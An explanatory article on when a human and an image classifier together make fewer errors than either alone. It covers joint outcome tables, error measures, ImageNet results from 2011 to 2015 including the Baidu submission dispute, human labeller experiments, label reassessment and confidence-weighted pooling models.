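# Combining people and machines in image recognition: when the pair makes fewer errors than either alone

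## How a person and a classifier can be combined, and how their errors are counted

Image classification is the task of assigning a picture to one of a set of categories, such as the species of a bird, the presence or absence of a tumour on a microscope slide, or a match or mismatch between two photographs of a face. Programs that learn from labelled examples now do this work alongside people, and on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, they overtook a trained human labeller in the mid-2010s. Even a program with a lower overall error rate can be wrong on pictures that a person gets right. Because the two tend to fail on different pictures, combining their answers could produce fewer errors than either makes alone. Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice. The disagreement matters because many institutions have a person check a machine's output on the assumption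 that the check removes errors, although it can also add them.

### What the person and the classifier each supply

An image classifier computes a score for every label on a fixed list from the pixels of a picture. The scores usually add up to one, so they look like probabilities, such as 0.55 for wolf, 0.40 for husky, and 0.05 for all other labels combined. The label with the highest score is the classifier's answer, and that score serves as a measure of confidence.

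A human labeller supplies far less information than a classifier, giving one label, such as "husky", and sometimes a confidence rating. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, considered it impractical to ask people for a score on every possible label, so their participants gave one label per image and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Any method for merging the two kinds of answer has to deal with this mismatch. It does not affect error counts, which require only a record of whether each answer was right or wrong.

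### Pooling, advice and deferral

A hybrid is any arrangement in which the final label depends on both a person and an algorithm. There are three main kinds.

In *pooling*, the person and the algorithm judge the same image separately, and a fixed formula combines their answers. For example, a teacher and a marking program could each grade an essay without seeing the other's mark, and an examination board could then average the two marks. The formula can also give more weight to the more confident answer. Steyvers and colleagues built a pooling formula for images, and *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the approach to language models.

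In *advice*, the person sees the algorithm's output and then makes the final decision. A spelling checker, for example, underlines a word, and the writer changes it or leaves it alone. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, distinguish designs that show the algorithm's suggestion together with the problem from designs that show it only after the person has committed to a first answer. Other designs show the suggestion after a delay, or only when the person asks for it.

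*Deferral* is a rule that sends each image either to the algorithm or to the person. In postal sorting, for example, a machine reads the addresses it can and passes the rest to a clerk. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) distinguishes deferral, where only one of the two produces the final label for each item, from arrangements that integrate two judgements on the same case. Of these arrangements, only deferral lets the person skip some images.

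Researchers have studied some ways of combining people and AI more than others. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) gathered 106 experiments that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the algorithm's input. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. Most general findings about "human-AI teams" are therefore about people making decisions with advice from an AI.

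### The joint outcome table

Suppose a person and a classifier separately label the same 100 images, and someone then compares both sets of answers with a reference label, such as an expert panel's verdict or a laboratory result. The images fall into four groups. The numbers here are invented.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 78 | 7 | 85 |
| Person wrong | 10 | 5 | 15 |
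| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, used a table of this form for pairs of programs, and it works equally well when one of the pair is human. The person's error is 15 per cent and the machine's is 12 per cent. Both are wrong on 5 images. The share of images that both get wrong is the *oracle error*. An imaginary referee who picked the right answer whenever either gave it would still fail on those 5 images, so no way of choosing between the two answers can do better.

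The two remaining cells pull in opposite directions. On 7 images the person could correct the machine. On 10 the person could spoil a right answer. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, call these shares the opportunity and the risk, and they show that the gain available over the better of the two judges is always the smaller of them. The derivation is short. Write *b* for the share both get wrong, *c* for the share on which the person could correct the machine and *s* for the share on which the person could spoil its answer. Then

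- the person's error is *b* + *s* = 5 + 10 = 15;
- the machine's error is *b* + *c* = 5 + 7 = 12;
- the better judge's error is *b* + min(*c*, *s*) = 12.

Always choosing the better of the two answers reduces the error to *b*, so the pair can improve on the better judge by at most min(*c*, *s*), which is 7 points here. If the person could correct none of the machine's errors, *c* would be zero and adding the person could not reduce the machine's error.

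Real deferral rules choose imperfectly, and the same cells can be used to calculate the effect on the error rate. Suppose a rule hands 20 images to the person, including 5 of the 7 that the person would correct and 3 of the 10 that the person would spoil. For the other 12 images handed over, it makes no difference who answers. The error rate falls from the classifier's 12 per cent to 12 − 5 + 3 = 10 per cent. A rule that handed over 3 of the 7 and 5 of the 10 would raise it to 14 per cent.

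Shi and colleagues filled in such a table with measured data, though for text questions and records of AI agents' behaviour rather than images. Committees of human raters were right on 62.5 per cent of 3,957 items, and a version of the language model Claude Sonnet on 65.3 per cent. Only the committees were right on 12.7 per cent of items, and only the model on 15.5 per cent. A perfect referee would thus have reached 78.0 per cent, a gain of 12.7 points over the model. The actual selection rules did far worse. Even with the best-performing rule picked for each of 260 set-ups, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. The oracle error is only a lower bound, so a low value does not predict how well a working system will perform.

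How low the floor lies depends on *error correlation*, meaning how far the person and the machine tend to fail on the same images. Keep the two error rates at 15 and 12 per cent and move only the overlap. If every image that defeats the machine also defeats the person, both are wrong on 12 images and there is nothing to gain. If their errors never coincide, the oracle error is zero. Statistically independent errors would coincide on 0.15 × 0.12, or 1.8 per cent of images. The invented table has 5, so its errors overlap more than chance would produce, and the usual correlation coefficient for such a table comes to

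(78 × 5 − 7 × 10) / √(85 × 15 × 88 × 12) ≈ 0.28,

where 0 stands for independence and 1 for complete coincidence. Two error rates on their own therefore never settle whether a pair is worth forming.

One can fill in the table only after the reference labels are known. As Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, a doctor cannot use a measure of this sort to decide whom to believe about a current patient. The table also requires the person's unaided answers, because people who have already seen the machine's output may repeat its mistakes. Shi and colleagues found that raters given machine assistance shared more errors with the model than unassisted raters did. Finally, the floor applies only when the final answer must be either the person's or the machine's. A person who said "dog" may look again after seeing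 the machine's "fox" and settle on "coyote".

When a machine advises a person, counting errors requires recording whether the person's first answer, the machine's answer and the final decision were each right or wrong. Campagner and colleagues list the eight patterns that result. In the most worrying one, the person was right, the machine was wrong and the final decision was wrong. They link this pattern to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In another, the person was wrong, the machine was right and the person kept the wrong answer.

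### Measures of error

The *error rate* is the share of images that a person or classifier gets wrong, so 12 wrong out of 100 is 12 per cent. When a list of labels is long and full of near-duplicates, researchers often allow five guesses per image. The *top-5 error* is the share of images whose reference label is not among the five guesses, so a classifier that puts "cocker spaniel" third for a photograph of a cocker spaniel counts as right. The same classifier might have an error rate of 20 per cent on its first guess and a top-5 error of 4 per cent. The two figures are not comparable, so a percentage quoted without its measure can mislead.

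Medical errors need to be divided further, because missing a disease and raising a false alarm are different mistakes. *Sensitivity* is the share of diseased cases that a judge flags, so flagging 18 out of 20 slides with cancer gives 90 per cent. *Specificity* is the share of healthy cases that the judge clears, so clearing 76 out of 80 healthy slides gives 95 per cent. The overall error rate in this example is 6 per cent, but when disease is rare, a low overall rate can conceal many missed cases. If 1 slide in 100 contains cancer, a judge who calls every slide healthy has an error rate of 1 per cent and a sensitivity of zero.

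When a classifier outputs a score, lowering the threshold for flagging disease finds more disease but also flags more healthy people. The *AUC* (area under the curve) measures performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. With scores of 0.9 and 0.4 for two diseased slides and 0.6 and 0.2 for two healthy ones, the diseased slide scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scoring would give 0.5. Because the AUC measures how well the scores rank cases rather than the share of cases classified correctly, subtracting it from one does not give an error rate.

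*Calibration* is the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A classifier that assigns 80 per cent confidence to each of 100 images is well calibrated at that level if it is right on 80 of them, and overconfident if it is right on only 60. Good calibration alone is not enough to decide which images to pass to a person. A classifier with 88 per cent accuracy that reported 88 per cent confidence on every image would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help identify the 12 images in 100 that it got wrong. The scores must also separate right answers from wrong ones, and an AUC computed from the scores measures how well they do this. Shi and colleagues found AUCs of 0.73 and 0.68 for the stated confidence of two language models and 0.64 for the level of agreement among their human raters, all above chance but none strong.

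### Complementarity and augmentation

A hybrid can be an improvement in two senses, which reports of success often conflate. *Complementarity* means the hybrid is more accurate than either the person or the algorithm alone. *Augmentation* means only that it is more accurate than the person alone, whether or not it beats the algorithm.

Suppose the person in the invented table now sees the machine's answers. The person keeps a correct answer on just 1 of the 7 images that only the machine gets wrong, and keeps a wrong answer on 3 of the 10 that only the person gets wrong. The final error is 12 − 1 + 3 = 14 per cent. A hospital that compared its staff with and without the software would report a benefit, because the error fell from 15 to 14 per cent, but using the machine alone would have lowered it to 12 per cent.

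Vaccaro and colleagues describe results of both kinds from one set of experiments that kept the interface and the machine's accuracy the same. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and people with the AI's advice 69 per cent. The combination did 14 points better than people alone, which is augmentation, but 4 points worse than the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone reached 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent, which is complementarity. In the pooled results of all the experiments in their review, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than the better of person and machine.

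Augmentation is a weak test because a person can pass it without contributing anything. As Steyvers and Kumar observe, anyone who always follows the advice of a more accurate machine will do better than they would alone. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) note in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* that many studies reporting that teams outperform people do not examine whether the teams also outperform the AI. Augmentation is still an appropriate test where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Complementarity is purely relative, so a person and a machine that are both inaccurate can achieve it together and still perform poorly.

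"Complementarity" here means that a person and a machine together make fewer errors than either alone, which Vaccaro and colleagues call "synergy". Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" for a different comparison, in which a person paired with a machine has to make fewer errors than both a pair of people and a pair of machines.

### Three positions and the questions between them

Supporters of pooling think a formula should combine independent human and machine judgements, because each then cancels some of the other's errors. Sceptics of human checking think a person who can overrule a more accurate machine will introduce more errors than they correct. Supporters of deferral would send each image to whichever of the two is more likely to classify it correctly.

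Every hybrid depends on human and machine errors differing, because if the two made all the same errors, neither could correct the other. Much of the dispute is about how much they differ. The requirement can be hard to meet. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on the correlation between the two sets of errors and finds that current models do not naturally meet them on a range of forecasting tasks. Whether they meet them on images has to be measured separately.

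How well advice works depends on whether people notice when the machine is wrong. Pooling doesn't depend on this, because the person never sees the machine's output. Deferral depends instead on the rule that decides whether the person or the machine gets each image.

The last question is whether a person still adds anything to a much better machine. According to the model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), an assisted person can beat both the unaided person and the machine only if improving machines become good enough to help the person before they become good enough to replace the person. The more the person and the machine overlap, the narrower the range of machine ability in which the pair makes fewer errors than either alone.

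## ImageNet from 2011 to 2015: how classifiers overtook a trained human labeller

By the end of 2015, the best image classifiers made fewer errors than a trained human labeller on ImageNet's standard test. They improved over several years of an annual contest, whose organisers also tested two people on the same photographs. With the human results, we can use real data to fill in a joint outcome table for one person and one program.

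### The challenge

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge began in 2010. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe how they built and ran it. Each team received about 1.2 million training photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories, and 50,000 more to check its program's progress. The program then labelled 100,000 test photographs (150,000 in the first year). From 2011, the organisers kept the test labels secret and scored entries on their own server.

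Many of the categories are much narrower than everyday words. From 2012 the list included 120 breeds of dog, so "dog" was not an acceptable answer. The organisers searched the web for pictures using each category's name. Several paid online workers then voted on whether each picture showed that category.

The organisers ranked entries by top-5 error, the share of images for which none of a classifier's five guesses matched the reference label. Allowing five guesses matters because a photograph of a desk may also show a monitor, a keyboard and a lamp, while its label names only one of these objects.

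The table lists the lowest top-5 error in each year of the contest among entries that used only the organisers' training data. It also includes three results that companies published between contests in 2015.

| Date | Entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% |
| 2012 | SuperVision, University of Toronto | 16.4% |
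| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet, Google | 6.7% |
| February 2015 | Microsoft Research, outside the contest | 4.94% |
| February 2015 | Google, outside the contest | 4.82% |
| May 2015 | Baidu, outside the contest (disputed) | 4.58% |
| December 2015 | Microsoft Research | 3.57% |

The organisers replaced 321 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012, so the earliest rows are only roughly comparable with the rest. The test photographs stayed the same from 2012 to 2014, and the winning entry's error rate fell from 16.4 to 6.7 per cent over that period.

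### What changed at each step

The winners of 2010 and 2011 used hand-designed features. Their programs described small patches of each picture by measures such as the direction of edges, condensed those descriptions into one long list of numbers, and trained a fairly simple classifier on the lists. The Xerox team won in 2011 with an error rate 2.4 percentage points below the previous year's. Its main refinement was to use much longer lists and compress them.

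In 2012 the Toronto team dropped the hand-designed features. Its entry, now better known as AlexNet, was a deep convolutional neural network, which passes a picture through a series of layers, each sliding small filters over the output of the layer before. The network learned its filters from the training pictures, starting from raw colour values. The team trained its 60 million adjustable numbers on graphics processors. To stop the network from merely memorising the training pictures, the team used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. The runner-up, which still used the older methods, had an error of 26.2 per cent, almost ten points higher than AlexNet's.

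Nearly every team then moved to convolutional networks. Clarifai won in 2013 by averaging the outputs of several large ones, whose design it chose using a technique for visualising what a network's layers respond to. In 2014, Google's GoogLeNet processed each picture at several scales. It also had extra layers that shrank the data between steps, which let the network be deeper and wider without much more computation.

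The next advance came from more careful training. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) changed how networks use the rectifier, a simple function in each unit that passes positive signals on and replaces negative ones with zero. The team let the network learn how much of each negative signal to keep, and worked out how large its random starting weights should be. A rectifier discards about half of the signal, so a starting rule that doesn't correct for this halves the signal's variance at every layer, leaving about a billionth after thirty layers. Drawing the weights from a distribution with standard deviation √(2/*n*), where *n* is the number of inputs to a unit, prevents the loss. A 30-layer network that did not learn at all with the older rule learned with the new one. Six of the team's networks together reached an error rate of 4.94 per cent, and the best single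 network reached 5.71.

Being able to train a deeper network did not yet make it more accurate. The 30-layer network had a top-5 error of 16.6 per cent, against 13.3 for one with 14 layers. Ten months later the same four researchers solved this problem. In He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, they showed that an ordinary 34-layer network did worse than an 18-layer one even on its own training pictures, so memorising could not be the cause. Their remedy was a shortcut that carries a layer's input *x* past the next few layers and adds it back to their output:

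*y* = *F*(*x*) + *x*

The layers in between only have to learn the correction *F*(*x*). If no correction would help, they can push it towards zero, and the extra depth does no harm. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network had a first-guess error of 25.0 per cent, compared with 27.9 per cent for the 18-layer network. The team built networks of up to 152 layers, and a combination of its networks won the 2015 contest with a top-5 error of 3.57 per cent. The result was announced on 10 December (ImageNet, 2015).

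### The dispute over Baidu's result

In May 2015 *Deep Image*, by Wu, Yan and colleagues at the Chinese search company Baidu, claimed a record low error rate of 4.58 per cent. The team had built a supercomputer with 144 graphics processors and trained networks on copies of the photographs with altered colours, darkened edges and simulated lens effects. They also trained some networks on higher-resolution pictures, which helped with small objects, and averaged the predictions of six networks.

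The dispute was over how the team had used the test server. Each group could submit two sets of answers a week, a limit meant to stop anyone from tuning a program to the test pictures. ImageNet announced on 19 May that one group had got round the limit by opening several accounts. On 2 June it identified the group as a Baidu team and said the team had used at least 30 accounts and made at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. The limit would have allowed about 48 in that time. The team made more than 40 of its submissions within five days in March.

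The organisers explained that this could have helped, because a team that submits many nearly identical programs can report whichever happens to score best and use the test scores to decide what to develop next. The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's and asked it to stay out of the challenge for 12 months.

With 100,000 test pictures and an error rate near 5 per cent, luck alone moves a score by about 0.07 points either way. If 200 equally good programs had independent luck, the one with the best score would look about 0.2 points better than it was. Programs from one team share most of their luck, so the real effect of picking the best score was probably smaller. There is no such simple limit on the gain from the second route, choosing methods by their test scores. For comparison, Baidu's lead over Google's 4.82 per cent was 0.24 points.

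Ren Wu apologised on the team's behalf in a message that the organisers passed on, and called the extra submissions a mistake. Baidu later dismissed him after an internal inquiry. Wu denied that the team had broken any rules and called the allegation of cheating "completely baseless" (AIwire, 2015). The affair barely affects the comparison with people, because Microsoft and Google had already published error rates below the human figure of 5.1 per cent.

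### The human labellers

Russakovsky and colleagues got that human figure from an experiment they ran to put GoogLeNet's result in perspective. Nobody knows all 1,000 categories, so the organisers built a web page that showed a test photograph beside the full list, with related categories next to each other and 13 example pictures for each. The labeller could scroll or search by text, then choose up to five categories. Karpathy, one of the organisers, put a version of the page online and invited visitors to try to beat GoogLeNet.

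Two people took the test after practising on other ImageNet pictures. The first, whom the organisers call A1, practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500 test photographs. The second, A2, practised on 100 and labelled 258. They averaged about one picture a minute, so A1's test photographs would have taken roughly 25 hours. Some pictures took moments, while an unfamiliar kind of dog, bird or monkey could take several minutes.

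In 2014, A1 made fewer errors than GoogLeNet on the same 1,500 photographs, with a top-5 error of 5.1 per cent against 6.8. A2 made about twice as many errors as GoogLeNet on the smaller set, 12.0 per cent against 5.8. Almost half of A2's errors occurred because A2 didn't notice that the right category was on the list.

A1's lead over GoogLeNet was probably real. The organisers compared the two error rates as if they came from separate samples and found a one-sided *p*-value of 0.022, meaning that chance would produce a lead this large about once in 45 tries. Since both labelled the same photographs, they can also be compared on just the 118 where one was right and the other wrong. A1 was right on 72 of these, which gives a one-sided *p*-value of about 0.008.

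Russakovsky and colleagues then went through the errors by hand. Their approximate counts show how differently A1 and GoogLeNet failed.

| Source of error | GoogLeNet (102 errors) | A1 (76 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Several objects in the picture | 24 | 12 |
| Wrong reference label | about 5 | about 5 |
| Very small or thin object | 22 | 0 |
| Photo filter that distorts colour or contrast | 13 | 0 |
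| Drawing, toy, statue or other abstract depiction | 6 | 0 |
| Fine distinction, such as between dog breeds | 7 | 28 |
| Not knowing that the category was on the list | not applicable | 18 |
| Too few example pictures of the category | not applicable | 4 |

The remaining errors had various causes, such as extreme close-ups or mostly hidden objects. A person can tell from the position of a hand that a few barely visible feathers belong to a quill. GoogLeNet often missed objects that small, even when nothing else was in the picture. It was far better at telling apart breeds that look alike to most people.

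### What "human level" meant

When He and colleagues announced in February 2015 that they had surpassed human-level performance, they were comparing their system with A1, one person who was well practised by the standards of the experiment and had labelled 1,500 photographs. A sample of that size leaves a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points either way, so A1's underlying error rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 4.0 to 6.2 per cent. Microsoft's 4.94 per cent, Google's 4.82 and Baidu's 4.58 all lie inside that range. Only the 3.57 per cent result of December 2015 falls clearly below it.

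A less practised person would have been much easier to beat. For *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), AI Impacts, a group that studies the pace of AI progress, had five untrained people use Karpathy's page. Their top-5 error rates ranged from 11 to 26 per cent, with a median of 19. These figures are only a rough guide, because the five were friends and colleagues working at their own pace. By that guide, AlexNet passed the typical beginner in 2012, and GoogLeNet passed all five in 2014.

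A more practised person might have been harder for machines to beat. Of A1's 76 errors, 22 came from not knowing the list or from having too few examples, which have little to do with eyesight. Without them, A1's error rate would have been 3.6 per cent, almost exactly the machine result of December 2015. Russakovsky and colleagues expected practice to reduce these errors, and specialists in dogs or birds to make fewer of the fine-grained ones. They also predicted that people would soon need significant effort, expertise and time to beat the best programs.

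He and colleagues cautioned that their result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision in general, since programs still made obvious mistakes on everyday objects that people recognise easily. Their program made no errors in 113 of the 1,000 categories but failed on 49 per cent of letter openers and 36 per cent of restaurants. Wu and colleagues were less guarded. They opened their paper with the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov and wrote that history was repeating itself, although Kasparov was the world champion and A1 was a labeller who had practised on 500 pictures.

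### The joint outcome table for A1 and GoogLeNet

On the 1,500 photographs, A1's errors and GoogLeNet's overlapped as follows.

| | GoogLeNet right | GoogLeNet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 right | 1,352 | 72 | 1,424 |
| A1 wrong | 46 | 30 | 76 |
| Total | 1,398 | 102 | 1,500 |

A1 and GoogLeNet both failed on 30 photographs. A perfect referee, choosing the correct answer whenever either gave one, would have made only those 30 errors, 46 fewer than A1's 76. This oracle error rate is 2.0 per cent, compared with 5.1 for A1 alone and 6.8 for GoogLeNet alone. It is also well below the 3.57 per cent that the best networks reached a year later without a person, though on a different sample of pictures.

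The errors still overlapped much more than they would by chance. If A1 and GoogLeNet had failed independently, both would have been wrong on about 5 photographs (0.051 × 0.068 × 1,500). A1 failed on 29 per cent of the photographs that GoogLeNet got wrong and on only 3 per cent of those it got right. The correlation between their errors was 0.30. Some of the overlap may come from the answer key, because about 5 of the 1,500 reference labels were wrong and a wrong label tends to count against both. Pictures crowded with objects were also hard for both.

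GoogLeNet failed on 15 of the 258 photographs that A2 labelled, and A2 got 8 of those 15 right. A referee who picked the right answer whenever either gave it would therefore have cut GoogLeNet's error from 5.8 to 2.7 per cent, even though A2 made about twice as many errors as GoogLeNet. A referee who chose badly could have raised the error instead, because A2 was wrong and GoogLeNet was right on another 24 photographs.

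Russakovsky and colleagues did a similar calculation for two people. Of the 204 photographs that A1 and A2 had both labelled, both were wrong on only 5, or 2.4 per cent. They took this to suggest that groups of people might do better than individuals. They did not try the same with a person and a program, and no one ran a hybrid of A1 and GoogLeNet. The 2.0 per cent is a lower limit on such a hybrid's error rate, calculated afterwards from the answer key, and the selection rules that Shi and colleagues tested on text did not come close to that kind of limit. Steyvers and colleagues later tested pooling on ImageNet photographs with added noise.

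A workable rule based on the kinds of error might have captured part of the gain. If GoogLeNet had labelled the pictures that called for a fine distinction between similar animals, and A1 had labelled the rest, GoogLeNet's 7 errors of that kind would have replaced A1's 28. The total would have dropped from 76 to about 55, an error rate of 3.7 per cent. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that someone could pick out the fine-grained pictures in advance, and that GoogLeNet made no errors on them for other reasons, such as a photo filter.

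### Reassessing the labels

All these figures are calculated on the assumption that the reference labels are correct. Russakovsky and colleagues had checked 1,500 of the labels and found 5 mistakes, a precision of 99.7 per cent. They checked only whether the labelled object was in the picture, not whether other labels would have been just as good.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, found three weaknesses in the labels. Many pictures show several equally prominent objects but carry only one label. The original labellers judged one category at a time, so they could accept a plausible label without seeing a better one. One picture labelled "quill" showed a feather boa, and one labelled "passenger car" showed a school bus. Some categories are also practically duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

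To correct this, they relabelled the 50,000 validation pictures, which researchers use to check progress. They started with 19 image classifiers and chose six whose suggestions, together with the original label, covered 97 per cent of the labels that experts had given to a trial set. Where every classifier agreed with the original label, they kept it. For the other 24,889 pictures, five people judged whether each suggested label applied, seeing up to eight labels at a time. A statistical model then merged the five answers, giving less weight to error-prone raters. The team dropped 3,163 pictures that were left with no label, and the remaining 46,837 had 57,553 labels in total. A classifier's first guess now counted as right if it matched any of a picture's labels.

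People and machines also produced the new labels together, with programs proposing labels and people deciding which to accept. The weakness of this method is that it could not include a correct label that neither the programs nor the original workers had suggested.

Progress looked slower under the new scoring. Among the weaker half of the classifiers that Beyer and colleagues compared, each extra point of accuracy on the old labels went with an extra 0.86 points on the new ones, but among the stronger half it went with only 0.51. This was partly because the better classifiers had learned biases in the original labels. For example, pictures of desktop computers usually show a monitor and a keyboard too. Choosing at random among the correct labels for these pictures would match the original label about 30 per cent of the time, but two of the leading classifiers matched it 71 per cent of the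 time.

This also affects the comparison between people and programs, because a classifier trained on 1.2 million of ImageNet's labels can learn which of several correct answers the answer key tends to use, while A1 had seen a few hundred labels. Allowing five guesses reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Crowded pictures accounted for 12 of A1's errors and 24 of GoogLeNet's.

By 2020, classifiers were more accurate than ImageNet's original labels in some comparisons. When a recent classifier and the original label disagreed and only one was right according to the new labels, the classifier was right more often. A combination of the three best classifiers scored 91.2 per cent on its first guess, higher than the original labels would have scored.

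Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, repeated the human test with more people, training five labellers, and made the scoring fairer by accepting any correct label for a picture. Only the newest classifiers of 2020 matched the best labeller. On the 590 categories that are objects rather than living things, people were still about 4 points more accurate than the best classifier. This suggests that the 2015 claims that classifiers had overtaken people were about five years early, at least when the comparison is with a well-trained person and allows only one guess per picture.

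Two years later, in *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed by hand every remaining mistake of a few leading classifiers. By then, these classifiers were right on about 97 per cent of pictures under multi-label scoring. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes were acceptable answers, but about 40 per cent were plainly wrong to a human reviewer, so a person could still have caught some errors.

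## The case for pooling: why two imperfect judges can beat both

A person who correctly labels some of the images a classifier gets wrong is useful only if there is a way to tell those images from the ones where the classifier is right and the person is wrong. Supporters of pooling rely on a formula for this, which weights two separate judgements by how sure each judge was. Steyvers and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, have made the most detailed case for doing this with images. They argue that the less accurate of the two can still improve on the other's answers, whether it is the person or the classifier.

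### Whom to believe when two judges disagree

A1 and GoogLeNet were both wrong on 30 of their 1,500 photographs, and exactly one of them was right on another 118. Always following A1 on those 118 gives 76 errors in total, the same as A1 alone, and always following GoogLeNet gives 102. Tossing a coin each time gives 89 on average, so none of these rules beats A1. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) point out in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* that a weighted vote between two judges can never be more accurate than the better judge, because the judge with the larger weight wins every disagreement.

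Larger groups can gain accuracy from voting alone. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority of independent jurors is more accurate than any one of them, provided that each is right more often than not. If three jurors are each right 70 per cent of the time, all three are right in 34.3 per cent of cases and exactly two in 44.1 per cent, so the majority is right in 78.4 per cent. A random forest, a classifier made of many simple decision trees that vote, uses the same principle. Boosting also builds a classifier from many weak ones, but it uses past cases to decide how much weight to give each vote.

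In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) explain that juries and random forests work because their members' errors are at least partly independent, while boosting works because the program learns how its members behave together. When a person and a machine disagree, there is no third vote to break the tie, so a formula for combining their answers needs other information. The most readily available is how confident each of them is.

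The clue can be fairly weak. Suppose there are only two labels, and the formula keeps every answer on which the two judges agree. When they disagree and the formula follows the person, the pair gains a correct answer over the machine if the person is right and loses one if the person is wrong. The pair therefore beats the machine exactly when the person is right in more than half of those cases. Similarly, it beats the person exactly when the machine is right in more than half of the disagreements where the formula follows the machine. Campagner and colleagues prove that these two conditions together are necessary and sufficient for complementarity.

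In the invented example of 100 images, the person made 15 errors and the machine 12. Both were wrong on 5 images, and they disagreed on 17. Suppose a formula selects the person's answer on 9 of those 17 and is right on 6, and selects the machine's answer on the other 8 and is right on 7. The pair then makes 9 errors, 5 shared and 4 from wrong selections, which is fewer than either judge made alone.

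### Adding up the evidence on one image

Suppose a photograph shows either a wolf or a husky, and the two are equally common. A classifier gives husky a probability of 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1. A person is 90 per cent sure that it is a wolf, or odds of 9 to 1. Assume that both are well calibrated and that their judgements are independent once the true answer is fixed, so that among photographs of wolves, for example, knowing the person's answer doesn't help predict the classifier's. We can then multiply their odds for wolf, 9 × 1/4, to get 2.25 to 1, or a probability of 69 per cent.

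Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the odds is known as the *log-odds*. Counting evidence for wolf as positive and evidence for husky as negative, the sum is

ln 9 − ln 4 = 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81

and a positive total means wolf. If the classifier had also favoured wolf, with the same 80 per cent confidence, the odds would have been 36 to 1, or 97 per cent.

A simpler rule is to average the two probabilities, which gives wolf 55 per cent when the judges disagree and 85 per cent when they agree. With two judges and two labels, averaging and adding log-odds both always choose the more confident judge's label, but they differ in how sure the pair ends up. An average always lies between the two original probabilities, so on any single image it cannot be closer to the truth than the better of the two judges. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity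 in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) calls this property *internality* and derives from it an impossibility theorem for two-label problems. The theorem scores the probabilities that a rule produces. Averaging can still reduce the number of wrong labels over many images, because the more confident judge is not always the same one. Adding log-odds does not have internality, since it can combine 80 and 90 per cent into 97.

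Adding log-odds counts shared evidence twice. If the person and the classifier both chose wolf because of snow in the background, they used the same clue, so the combined estimate of 97 per cent is too high.

### How correlation limits the gain

Steyvers and colleagues allow for shared evidence with a model in which each judge has a hidden score for every possible label of an image. The scores are on the log-odds scale and scatter around an average in a bell curve. How accurate the pair can be depends on a single number, *r*:

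*r*² = (*a*H² + *a*M² − 2ρ·*a*H·*a*M) / (σ²(1 − ρ²))

- *a*H is the person's average score for the true label, on a scale where wrong labels average zero. A higher value means that the true label stands out more clearly.
- *a*M is the same quantity for the machine.
- σ is the spread of the scores around their averages, which this version of the formula takes to be the same for both judges.
- ρ is the correlation between the person's scores and the machine's for the same label. It is 0 if the two vary independently and 1 if they rise and fall together exactly.

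The number *r* measures how far the true label stands out from a wrong one when the two judges' scores are weighted in the best possible way. With *L* labels, the pair is right when the combined score of the true label is higher than those of all *L* − 1 wrong ones. The probability of this is

accuracy = ∫ Φ(*x*)^(*L*−1) φ(*x* − *r*) d*x*

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(*x*) is the share of it that lies below *x*. With many labels a computer has to work out the integral, but accuracy always rises with *r*. With two labels it is simply Φ(*r*/√2).

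Take two judges who each make 10 per cent errors on a two-label task. For one judge alone, *r* is *a*/σ, and an accuracy of 90 per cent requires *a*/σ = 1.81. When the judges are equally good, the formula for the pair reduces to

*r* = (*a*/σ) · √(2 / (1 + ρ))

and gives the following results.

| Correlation of scores (ρ) | *r* | Error of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.81 | 10.0% |
| 0.7 | 1.97 | 8.2% |
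| 0.4 | 2.17 | 6.3% |
| 0 | 2.56 | 3.5% |

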